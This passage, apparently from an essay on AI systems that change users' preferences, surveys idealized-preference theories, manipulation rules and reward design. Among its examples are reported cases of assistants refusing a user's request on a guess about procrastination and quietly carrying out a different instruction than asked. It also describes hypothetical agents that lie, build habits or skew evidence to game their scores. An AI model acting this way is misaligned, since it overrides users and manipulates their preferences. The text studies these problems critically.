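Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss large changes. If a system has an even chance of moving a moderate voter from 5 to either 0 or 10 on a political scale, the average is still 5, so the gap is zero, though the voter is certain to become an extremist. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes. But someone also has to choose the measure of distance, the limits and the baseline, and the paper deliberately leaves those choices open.

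The paper adds other constraints, including one against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would rule out some tricks that the caps allow, such as getting someone to take up a hobby by lying about its health benefits. Another constraint limits how much people may regret the process at the end, but a system could satisfy it by changing people so that they regret the process less.

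### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones, because the difference depends on what the user thinks of the change. They distinguish several things a system could ask about. One is whether people want the preferences they have, since someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but want to like them. Another is how a preference changed, since people may welcome a new taste that comes from experience but resent the same taste if a company engineered it.

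One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers what a film contains. The system could also show users its estimate of their tastes, so that someone who watched a few musicals in one week could say that the week was unusual.

The developer would have to supply the predictions and put them in words that users understand. A surgeon can make patients more willing to have an operation by saying that 90% survive it rather than that 10% die, and the developer could describe a recommender's effects just as selectively. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could get consent the way Zinke's agent avoids resistance, by changing higher-order preferences first. They believe that these preferences are more stable, but don't know how easily a system could shift them.

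A system might skip the question and guess from past behaviour. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects reports of assistants that did something like this. In one, an assistant refused a user's request for a last image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, which it took as a sign of procrastination. The assistant may have been right that the user wanted to stop, but Yang objects that the user never authorized it to act on that interpretation.

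Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people in which some versions of an assistant openly resisted an instruction and others quietly carried out a different one. Open resistance made people less likely to finish the task. In one case, the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it as asked. People had the final say over the letter, but 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they had wanted to cancel.

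### Teachers and recruiters

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* proposes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because a rule that only prohibited influence would favour lock-in. Ammann compares the legitimacy of value change to that of political institutions, which depends on their procedures. Two people may both come to love jazz, but only one through a process we accept, so the difference in legitimacy can't lie in the preference itself. On this account, it depends on how far people determine the change themselves.

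This is a good description of the goal, but self-determination comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how to measure it and how much is enough. An optimizer could then target whatever signs of self-determination its designers measure. If they count how often users pause, ask questions and choose between options, a system can offer more pauses and options that all lead to the same outcome.

A music teacher and a recruiter who grooms teenagers for a violent movement may both get to know a teenager well, offer praise, choose what the teenager sees next and move in small steps. Neither the pupil nor the recruit can fully foresee what they will come to care about, and both may later be glad of the change.

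| Rule | Music teacher | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Leave preferences as they would have been | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Get consent to each small step | Allowed | Allowed, if the teenager agrees each time |
| Get approval afterwards | Allowed | Allowed, if the recruitment works |
| Never influence people without giving reasons | Forbidden to inspire by playing | Forbidden to flatter |
| Never hide the final aim | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the recruiter is open about it |

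The last rule works best, since grooming usually depends on concealment. But it wouldn't stop a recruiter who openly preaches violence, and an AI system trained only to raise satisfaction may have no hidden aim to disclose. Combining the rules would catch more recruiters, but each added rule makes teaching harder. Many people would even think a teacher was justified in manipulating a student into taking a course that later gave the student more control over her life.

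A designer who selects a system because of the way it changes users is responsible for that choice, even though all help influences people. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't by itself justify choosing the most beneficial one. *The Ethics of Manipulation* illustrates this well with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle someone to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

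### Law and company rules

Lawmakers have dealt with the difficulty partly by requiring harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

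This protects music teachers and would prohibit many automated recruiters. But it probably allows a companion app to make its users want to use it a little more each month, as long as nobody can show significant harm.

OpenAI's rules for its own models don't depend on harm in the same way. The 2025 version of its Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. An assistant that makes people easier to please is a borderline case, because it could be described as having no agenda except to give them what they want.

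## What people would want if informed and clear-headed

People can want the wrong thing even when nobody has manipulated them. Lena, a student, wants to be a trial lawyer because she loves courtroom dramas. She imagines arguing before juries every day, but most of the job is reading documents. She has never thought of teaching, which she would love. Getting Lena the job she wants would probably do her little good, even if nothing was wrong with how she came to want it.

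Many philosophers therefore count people's idealized preferences instead of their actual ones. Idealizing can add desires as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, but would love it. Sobel also explains why a desire theorist should care about information. If Lena would lose interest in the law once she saw what it involves, she wants a job she has falsely imagined rather than the real one. She needs an accurate forecast of each option, including how it would feel to live with it.

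### Four ways to idealize one person

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, and a desire is rational if it would survive this. Lena, who wants to be a lawyer, would picture herself sorting through boxes of emails, evening after evening. Her ambition is irrational if it would fade, but it passes even if it would survive only because her parents praised lawyers throughout her childhood.

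John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. When adding up people's preferences, Harsanyi also left out antisocial ones, such as those that come from envy or malice. Suppose an informed Lena would want to practise law with strength 6 and to teach with strength 5, but 4 of the 6 comes from a wish to humiliate a former classmate in court. If that wish survives Brandt's test, law wins by 6 to 5. Harsanyi would exclude the wish, which reduces law to 2, so teaching wins.

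Richard Arneson counts the preferences people would have on their own behalf after ideal deliberation, which Voorhoeve describes as thinking calmly and clearly, with all the relevant information and no errors. Calm deliberation should remove Lena's spite if it is just passing anger, but nothing in this definition excludes it if she wants the victory for her own sake. The requirement to reason well matters because information alone doesn't correct every bad desire. Heathwood describes someone who knows that dental work is in their long-term interest but still wants to avoid the drill, and picturing the drill more vividly would hardly help.

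Peter Railton's version relies on the advice of an idealized self. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition, in which a person A becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's situation and chooses means to ends without error. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, in A's actual circumstances, rather than what A+ would want for A+.

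Lena would benefit from spending a month in a law office before choosing a career. A fully informed Lena already knows what that month would be like, so she has no wish to go. If we simply satisfied the informed Lena's desires, we would cancel the visit because of knowledge the actual Lena lacks. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Railton avoids it by considering what the informed Lena would want the actual Lena to do, which can include spending the month there.

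Railton's wording creates a smaller difficulty. Suppose the informed Lena knows that she would love beekeeping, but the actual Lena has no evidence of this. It might be irrational for the actual Lena to start wanting to keep bees, and a rational adviser wouldn't want her to be irrational. The adviser would have to recommend a reasonable way for her to acquire the desire, such as visiting an apiary. So the adviser's recommendations depend partly on what Lena could learn.

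### Extrapolating a whole population

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that what a superintelligent AI does should be decided by what all of humanity would want if better informed and more clear-headed. In his simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

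The AI would model each person in as much detail as it needed, then predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The wish to be a better person can change the result even when no information is missing. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. If he would be horrified by his decision once he had outgrown his hatred, his volition doesn't include killing Steve. Lena's spite would also disappear if she wished she were less spiteful, though Harsanyi would exclude it whatever she wished.

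Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far the AI should trust such a prediction:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's volition is.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't get one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree and few strongly oppose them. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also thought the AI should set a few background rules for the world rather than manage the details of individual lives, so it would presumably leave Lena to choose her own career.

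While writing the essay, he came to see the proposal as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated volition would decide what should replace the procedure, and the replacement might be quite different. He accepted that this could go badly. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude everyone else. He declined to add a bill of rights, because he thought programmers would get some of the rights wrong and should not decide for humanity. He would allow only a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not change its plans.

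### Whether one mind can know every life

A fully informed adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. In 2009, he recalled an example from his early work in which someone tries to find out which of many possible first kisses would be best. They can't find out by trying them all, because only one kiss can be their first.

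*Against utilitarianism*, an online essay about the 1994 paper, distinguishes two ways an adviser might learn about different lives. The adviser could live them one after another and remember each, but then the memories would affect how the later lives felt. Forgetting each life before starting the next would keep the experiences accurate, but the adviser might then give different verdicts at different times, and it isn't clear which should count.

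Connie Rosati argues that some lives are too different for one personality to appreciate. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Appreciating each life from the inside normally takes a different kind of person. An adviser who could become both would be so changeable that they might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

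The order in which the adviser learns about the lives could also matter. Sobel points out that organizers of an ice cream tasting can clean people's palates and vary the order of the flavours. It is harder to undo one life's effects on someone's personality before she experiences the next. If the informed Lena experienced the lawyer's life first, she might become so combative that teaching seemed dull. If she experienced the teacher's life first, cross-examining a frightened witness might seem cruel. She would prefer law in one case and teaching in the other, though she had the same information in both. Ten possible lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. An agent could average the results, but it is unclear why an average across so many different versions of Lena should represent what she wants.

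*Against utilitarianism* describes one of several replies, by Stephen Campbell. He would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and award points, and he accepts that the resulting ranking would be accurate but not perfectly precise. Campbell expects different advisers to agree, which is plausible because they rank lives by how satisfying they feel, and anyone who had the same experiences should notice the same feelings. But a preference theorist wants to know which life Lena would prefer, and people who know exactly how two lives feel can still disagree about which one she would prefer.

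Anton Tupa replies that an adviser can judge a life without taking the point of view of the person living it. This may be enough for many ordinary choices, since a good careers adviser can tell Lena a lot about law without having practised it. The reply is less convincing for a first kiss or for having a child.

### Disagreement between informed selves

Even if someone could be fully informed, there may be many ways to inform them. David Velleman pointed out that nobody could know everything without a large change in their psychology, and that different changes might produce different desires. We also have to decide which version of a person to inform. A woman of fifty was once five and may live to be eighty, and the informed versions of her at those ages could want three different things.

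Voorhoeve's example of the artist and the banker shows that good reasoning doesn't guarantee agreement. Voorhoeve stipulates that Paul's preferences as an artist and his preferences as a banker are both ones Paul would have after ideal, well-informed deliberation. The artist and the banker still disagree about which life is better, though neither has made a mistake that the other could correct.

One reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we should say that neither life is better. A theory of well-being can reasonably leave such cases unranked, just as "bald" is a useful word despite borderline cases. But an agent still has to act, and if it may choose freely between unranked options, it can steer people towards whichever is easier to provide.

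### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also argues that an informed self may have no authority over the actual person. In Norlin's example, someone freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and would then probably want her to stop. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of them would want it.

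Railton's version deals with the pie example, because the adviser knows that the actual person hates chocolate and can recommend something else. It doesn't fully deal with the example of the friends, because the adviser's empathy may still affect the advice.

Sobel thinks critics exaggerate how alien informed desires are. If you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, the flavour suits you, even if you don't want any now. Visitors also ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good, and don't find the answers threatening. Sobel's point seems right for Lena, who would enjoy teaching with the personality she already has. It is less reassuring when becoming informed would itself change what the person cares about.

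In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the blunt friend wishes she were kinder, an adviser who speaks for that wish isn't a stranger to her. But this reply doesn't apply to someone who is content to be blunt.

Another response is to idealize people less. Bernard Williams required only that they have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately. Norlin suggests giving people the information they are capable of absorbing, which avoids Rosati's objections because the informed person stays recognizably the same. For Lena, this might mean a month in a law office, a month in a school and an honest talk with people who left each profession. But she might still miss a fact that would have changed her mind. Designers would also have to decide how much information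 is enough, and their answer may depend on what they think is good for people.

Yudkowsky's solution is to give more weight to our distant selves' objections than to their orders. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that chance is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. This precaution is sensible if inaction is safe, but it works less well in an emergency, when refusing to act may be more dangerous than acting.

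*On the limits of idealized values* is more sceptical, doubting that idealized values can provide a uniquely authoritative standard unless some strong empirical assumptions hold. It lists indeterminacy, circularity and passivity among the problems. If Lena's possible informed selves disagree, she can't rely only on finding out which one she would become, and at some point has to decide what to care about.

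### Present selves and future selves

Suppose an assistant has to find Lena a job, and the easiest one to find is data entry. She doesn't want it, but the assistant could gradually change her preferences until she does. Its designers could instead have it satisfy the preferences she would have if she were informed and clear-headed. Whether that removes the incentive to change her depends on whether they work out those preferences from what she wanted before the change or after it.

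The designers could count only what the present Lena would want if she were informed and clear-headed. She presumably wouldn't want to do data entry, or to become someone who wants to, so the assistant would gain nothing by changing her. But scoring the assistant on her actual present desires would protect her about as well, so the protection comes mainly from ignoring her future desires rather than from the added information.

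Ignoring future desires also makes it pointless for Lena to save for an old age she doesn't yet care about, even if she knows exactly how poor she will be. Parfit makes a stronger version of this point about pain. As Sobel (2011) describes the argument in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, someone could deliberate with full information and still have no present desire to avoid future agony, although they clearly have a reason to avoid it. Sobel replies that a theory based on people's attitudes can explain this reason, and that Parfit defines such theories too narrowly. One way to explain it is to count how much the person will dislike the agony when it comes. But that means counting future attitudes, some of which the assistant can influence.

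Perhaps the informed Lena already cares about her future self. If she wants a decent income at seventy, a theory based on her present desires can support saving. But if she wants her later self to get whatever that self wants, the assistant can again gain by making her later self want data entry. Infants are a harder case because, as Yudkowsky notes, a six-month-old has no idea of growing into an adult, so extrapolating only the infant's own wishes might not lead to adulthood. He would let the extrapolated wishes of the whole population help decide.

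The designers could instead count what every informed future self would want. The older Lena's desire for a pension would then count, but so would a desire for data entry if she kept it after learning all the facts. She might learn exactly how the assistant changed her and still enjoy the work. Full information would remove a desire that rests on a lie, but there is no general reason to expect it to remove other desires.

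This gives the assistant a reason to change its methods. Suppose it serves 100 people and can use either lies or slow habit-building to make them want data entry:

| Method | Come to want data entry | Would still want it if fully informed |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about the job | 90 | 10 |
| Slow habit-building | 60 | 50 |

If the assistant is scored on satisfying people's actual desires, it has an incentive to lie to them, because false beliefs can change what they want. Scoring it on the desires people would have if informed and clear-headed removes that incentive. But it also rewards the assistant for changing people more deeply, such as by building habits, so that their new desires would persist even if they knew the truth.

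### Changing the person or the evidence

Railton's A+ is A with more knowledge and better reasoning, so A+ inherits many of A's concerns. The assistant can therefore change A+'s advice by changing A, without deceiving A+. If it makes Lena timid on Monday, the informed Lena who advises her on Tuesday is a version of a timid person and may recommend a quiet job that she can easily get.

Designers can prevent this by fixing the starting point before the assistant has any influence. Yudkowsky would begin with humanity's billions "as they exist today". An AI that begins work after that date can't change who those people were. But recommender systems and chatbots may already have influenced them, and full information won't necessarily undo that. Later generations also depend on what today's people would want for them. This is less rigid than scoring by what people actually want today, because informed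 people might well want their descendants to decide for themselves. But if the AI updates its starting point to include those descendants, it will be consulting people it has helped to shape. Yudkowsky saw a related difficulty in having his AI look ahead to what people will value, since its own decisions would be among the main forces shaping that future. In 2004 he was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite regress.

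An optimizer can also skew the evidence about informed preferences. Nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want, so an agent has to estimate it from what people say and do. Suppose 100 students each spend a week sampling law and teaching, then say which they want. After a fair sample, 70 would choose law and 30 teaching. Assume these are their true informed preferences. The agent can find jobs for 40% of those who choose law and 90% of those who choose teaching. If it shows the students only the dullest legal work, just 10 choose law.

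| | Fair sample | Dull legal work only |
|---|---|---|
| Choose law | 70 | 10 |
| Choose teaching | 30 | 90 |
| Get the job they choose | 28 + 27 = 55 | 4 + 81 = 85 |
| Get the job they would want if informed | 28 + 27 = 55 | 4 + 27 = 31 |

An agent scored on the students' answers will choose the misleading sample, even though fewer of them end up with the job they would want if informed. The students' informed preferences are the same in both columns, and only the evidence of those preferences has changed.

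An agent that tried to satisfy its own best estimate of those preferences would have no such reason to mislead the students, because it would know that it had shown them only dull work and would give their answers less weight. The problem arises when the score comes from a fixed procedure, such as a questionnaire, that doesn't correct for how the agent selected the information. Having someone else choose the sample would remove this opportunity, as long as the agent couldn't influence that person too.

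## Whether the repairs bring back the value judgements they were meant to avoid

Whoever chooses the sample for the students has to decide what counts as a fair week in a law office. The week could contain each kind of work in proportion to the hours lawyers spend on it, or it could include one of the rare days in court that make some lawyers love the job. The students can't settle this by saying what they want, because what they want depends on which week they see.

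Critics suspect that every repair to the preference standard brings back the value judgements that the repairs were meant to avoid. The standard was attractive partly because nobody had to list what is good for people; each person filled Arneson's basket for themselves. But the repairs require decisions that can't be settled by people's preferences, and whoever makes those decisions will presumably rely on a view of what is good for people.

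The repairs might bring back value judgements without bringing back a list of goods. A designer who decides what counts as clear thinking makes a value judgement, but it is very different from deciding that friendship is worth more than money.

### Six open choices in one instruction

A designer who adopted most of the repairs might tell an assistant, "Help people get what they would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. Ignore wants that come from manipulation. Don't move anyone's wants away from the baseline if they object."

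Suppose Marta runs a bakery that her parents left her, and a chain offers to buy it. The assistant can encourage her to keep it or to sell it. The instruction leaves at least six choices open:

| Open choice | A setting that favours keeping the bakery | A setting that favours selling it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts she learns | Everything, including how each life would feel | What she could find out herself, such as the accounts |
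| In what order | Life at the bakery first, which attaches her to the customers | Life after the sale first, which makes early mornings seem unbearable |
| What counts as clear thinking | Picturing each option vividly | Weighing the options calmly, from a distance |
| Which influences are clean | Any that she can now question and still accepts | None that served someone else's purposes |
| Which baseline | What she would want with no adviser | What she would want with a good human adviser |
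| Whose objection is final | Marta's today | Marta's a year after the sale |

Each setting can be defended. The accounts show that the bakery barely makes a profit, and Marta can check any reasoning based on them. But if she also knew how much she would miss the place, she would keep it, and that knowledge seems to be part of being fully informed. Her parents praised baking throughout her childhood because they wanted someone to take over the shop. A designer could reasonably distrust a desire with that history, or accept it because Marta has thought about it since and still loves the work.

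If the baseline is what Marta would want with no adviser, she would go on wanting the bakery, and an assistant that talked her out of it would be moving her away from that baseline. If the baseline is what she would want after talking to a sensible friend who is good with numbers, the assistant changes nothing by persuading her to sell, because the friend would have done so by the spring. Her own objections depend on when she is asked. Today she objects to becoming someone who doesn't miss the bakery, but a year after the sale she would object to becoming someone who misses it again.

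Six choices with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the instruction. A designer could describe any of them as giving Marta what she would want if informed, clear-headed and free from manipulation. The designer can't choose a version just by consulting Marta's preferences, because the settings determine which of her preferences to consult.

The instruction still gives some guidance despite these choices. If the bakery's ceiling were about to collapse, an agent following any of the 64 versions would presumably tell Marta to get out. The settings matter when a person could be content with quite different lives, but that is also when an agent can most easily gain by steering them.

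### Why idealize desires at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good would idealize those desires. Sobel reports that Enoch compared idealizing desires to charging a watch's batteries. Charging them makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is a better guide to it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if Marta's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear what better-informed desires would be a better guide to.

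An idealizer could answer that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that many theories could be built to give plausible results, so a theory needs some other reason in its favour. Desire theorists can count actual desires, which fits the spirit of the theory but often gives terrible results, or they can idealize, in which case they seem to be adjusting the theory to match a view of the good that they already hold. A designer who prefers calm thinking because the calm Marta makes better decisions has the second problem.

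Sobel replies that idealization does aim at independent facts, but these are facts about what each option would be like, not about its value. Lena, for example, wanted a job she had imagined inaccurately. Sobel points out that people who test ice cream flavours can improve their procedure without knowing which flavour will win, and can even run the test double-blind. Sobel also doubts that idealizers are rigging the theory to guarantee particular answers. Someone trying to do that would be unlikely to choose full information as the test, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

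This is a good defence of idealization, and it helps with some of the six choices. If the aim is an accurate picture of each option, Marta should learn how each life would feel as well as what the accounts show. The designer should also try to cancel out any effect of the order in which she learns things. But accuracy doesn't settle which influences are clean, which baseline to use or whose objection is final. Marta could have a perfect picture of both lives and still want the bakery because of how her parents raised her.

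In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again notes that theorists of this kind rarely count all of people's actual responses, and asks why they privilege some over others. The question also applies to theorists who don't idealize but count only what people actually want for its own sake. In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dorsey argued that both sides overlook the different roles idealization can play. On Dorsey's view, the core idea of subjectivism requires idealizing people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

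Enoch concedes that the argument has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of analysing it. Designers can take this position too, since they need a workable target for a machine and don't have to claim to have discovered what "good" means. But they still have to explain why they chose one target over another, and part of the explanation will probably be that some results would be bad for people.

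### Reasons from outside the theory

Idealizing preferences doesn't remove the difficulty Zinke found in justifying a rule that favours existing ones. Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change even ideal preferences that people hold for their own sake. So a designer who counts only Marta's informed preferences still has to decide when the assistant should satisfy them and when it may replace them. If the designer appeals to Marta's autonomy or identity, they are again relying on a value from outside preference utilitarianism.

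Zinke fears that most variants of the rule have the same problem. One variant would distinguish deliberate changes of preference from unconscious ones, and another would allow changes that the person endorses on reflection. Both are sensible, but if only the amount of satisfaction matters, there is no reason to care about either distinction.

This argument is very strong against a preference utilitarian. It is weaker against a designer who never held that only satisfaction matters and can add that autonomy matters too. The designer then has to weigh two values against each other, but still doesn't need to rank baking against retirement.

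### One model with two stories

Designers can't get the missing judgement from the mathematics of an agent's situation either. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's and Diana's cases are formally identical, so any rule that chooses a policy from the mathematical structure alone must choose the same policy for both. If the right thing to do is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, the rule must be wrong about at least one of them. They imagine a single system that starts at random in one of the two situations, and conclude that whatever general objective its designers give it, there will be a situation it gets wrong.

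The argument depends on judging the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. Someone who would leave both people alone can apply the same rule to both cases, such as the unanimity rule.

One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Designers could add that conspiracy theories are false, or that Diana has often said she wants to exercise more. Carroll and colleagues answer that it will be very hard to include everything relevant in practice. Even if designers could, recording that some content is false would not change the best policy unless the objective penalized falsehood. Designers would still have to make the value judgement that separates Bob's case from Diana's, though a more detailed model would let them express it.

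Carroll and colleagues also prove that designers can rewrite any objective they choose for someone with changing preferences as an ordinary problem with a fixed reward. This works for bad objectives too, so it doesn't help designers decide which objective to choose.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Perhaps a system could discover the right settings by watching Marta closely enough to learn which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, then

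p(R) = π.

The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R. But for any reward function at all, there is a planner that produces π, namely one that produces π whatever the person wants. So behaviour by itself rules out no preferences. Suppose Marta turns down the chain's offer and opens the bakery every morning. All these explanations fit:

| What Marta wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
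| To keep the bakery | Well |
| To be free of the bakery | With a strong bias towards whatever she is used to |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| The opposite of whatever she does | By always picking the option she likes least |

Watching a person for longer doesn't show which explanation of her behaviour is right, because each can be made to fit everything she does. What she says about herself is also behaviour, so it doesn't help unless the observer assumes something about when to believe her. A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. If an agent knows nothing about the person's preferences, then for any policy it follows, there are possible preferences under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

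Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that the absurd explanations do very well. Given a description of what Marta does, it takes only a little more code to say that she wants nothing and does it anyway. It also takes very little code to reverse her preferences. Define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

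−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a person who wants the opposite of R and plans backwards behaves exactly like one who wants R and plans normally. The two explanations are almost equally simple, so simplicity can't distinguish what Marta wants from the reverse.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples rather than a proof. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

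Asking people which of their choices were mistakes does not solve the problem, because the answers vary. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about risk, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people report about their own values. A designer who relies on Marta's view of her mistakes therefore has to decide when and how to ask her.

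Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few simple ones will be enough to infer the rest from data. Their result supports the claim that the repairs bring back value judgements, but it gives no reason to think that those judgements must amount to a list of goods.

### Choosing a procedure without looking at the answer

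A defender of the repairs can accept that someone has to choose a procedure but deny that this means choosing what is good. A designer could require that people have no false beliefs, don't contradict themselves and consider their options in random order. A monk and a racing driver could both meet these conditions without changing how they live, so the conditions don't put any particular goods in Arneson's basket.

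Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, thinks there are too many possible conditions to choose between them without looking at their results. Sobel disagrees, and the ice cream test shows that people can sometimes choose a procedure for its accuracy alone. Designers could also commit to a procedure before anyone knows what it will recommend.

This defence works well against the charge that the repairs bring back a list of goods, but less well against the claim that they bring back value judgements. The choice between calm and vivid thinking depends partly on whether strong feelings distort people's judgement or show them what matters, and that isn't simply a question about accuracy. If Marta pictures her last day at the bakery and starts to cry, she has learned something true about how the day would feel, but that doesn't settle how much it should affect her decision.

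Designers can rely on the procedure alone if they are willing to accept whatever it recommends, but few would be. If it concluded that most people would want to spend their lives in pain, its designers would probably look for a fault in it. Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who may stop the AI after seeing the predicted outcome, makes this kind of check a formal step. This is a sensible precaution, but the judge needs some idea of which outcomes are bad.

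### Letting people choose the settings themselves

Designers could instead leave the open choices to the people affected. Voorhoeve describes two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes. One would give up the taste for fine dining for a love of music, and the other wouldn't. An agent that follows these higher-order preferences can offer concerts to the first and leave the second alone, without judging whether music is better than food. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model similarly, so that people can rate a change from one set of preferences to another.

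The most attractive reply is to appeal to people's higher-order preferences (their preferences about what to want), because the people whose lives are at stake then make the judgements. But these preferences can also come from ignorance or manipulation. If the designer counts only those that meet certain conditions, someone has to choose those conditions too.

One way to end this regress is to look for a setting that approves of itself. Let E(k) be the setting Marta would choose after thinking in the way that setting k requires. A setting is a stopping point if E(k) = k. With only two settings, calm and vivid thinking, there are four possibilities:

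| After calm thinking, she chooses | After vivid thinking, she chooses | Stopping points |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | Calm |
| Vivid | Vivid | Vivid |
| Calm | Vivid | Both |
| Vivid | Calm | None |

In the first two rows, Marta ends up with the same setting wherever she starts, so her own judgement settles the matter. In the third, she approves of whichever way of thinking she starts with, so whoever chooses her starting point decides the result. In the last, she switches back and forth forever. Nothing guarantees that people will be in the first two rows, and an assistant that can influence Marta might be able to move her from one row to another.

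The other way to end the regress is to accept what Marta says today, without idealizing it. If designers record her answer before the assistant has any influence, the assistant can't tamper with it. But this keeps any flaws in her answer, and it may hold her to views that she later gives up. It also offers little protection to people who want whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Voorhoeve thinks such people would lack the attitudes they need to be committed to any cause or relationship, but the rule would let an assistant change their preferences without limit.

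It is still defensible to accept what Marta says now and stop there, because people should have authority over their own lives. But Zinke could find no natural place for that value in preference utilitarianism.

### Pointing to values without listing them

When designers can't derive a judgement from people's preferences, they might be able to write a short instruction that points to judgements people already make. The charge assumes that they have to write the judgement down themselves. If you ask a friend to buy your daughter a book she will love, you don't have to describe her taste, however complicated it is. Yudkowsky's instruction to do what humanity would want if people knew more is similarly short, because it doesn't have to describe what people would want. A designer could also use "clear thinking" as a pointer and let the system learn what people mean by it.

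Armstrong and Mindermann partly support this reply. They observe that people routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree with one another. People must therefore share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, even though nobody has written them all down. A system might learn these assumptions from people's judgements of one another. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help others in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

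An instruction can refer to people's values without spelling them out, but it works only if something determines what it refers to. If you ask a friend to choose a book your daughter will love, the friend understands because you share assumptions about what loving a book involves. A system without those assumptions could conclude that your daughter loves the books she refuses to open. Designers could tell it to treat a choice as a mistake if most people would call it one, but even that short instruction contains the value judgement that most people's opinions about mistakes should count.

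The pointing reply therefore gives a stable stopping point when people's judgements agree, as they would about the collapsing ceiling, but it picks out several conflicting judgements when they don't. If half the people who know Marta think she is loyal to her parents and half think she is trapped by them, an instruction to use ordinary human judgement doesn't determine which half to follow.

### Negotiated standards in place of preferences

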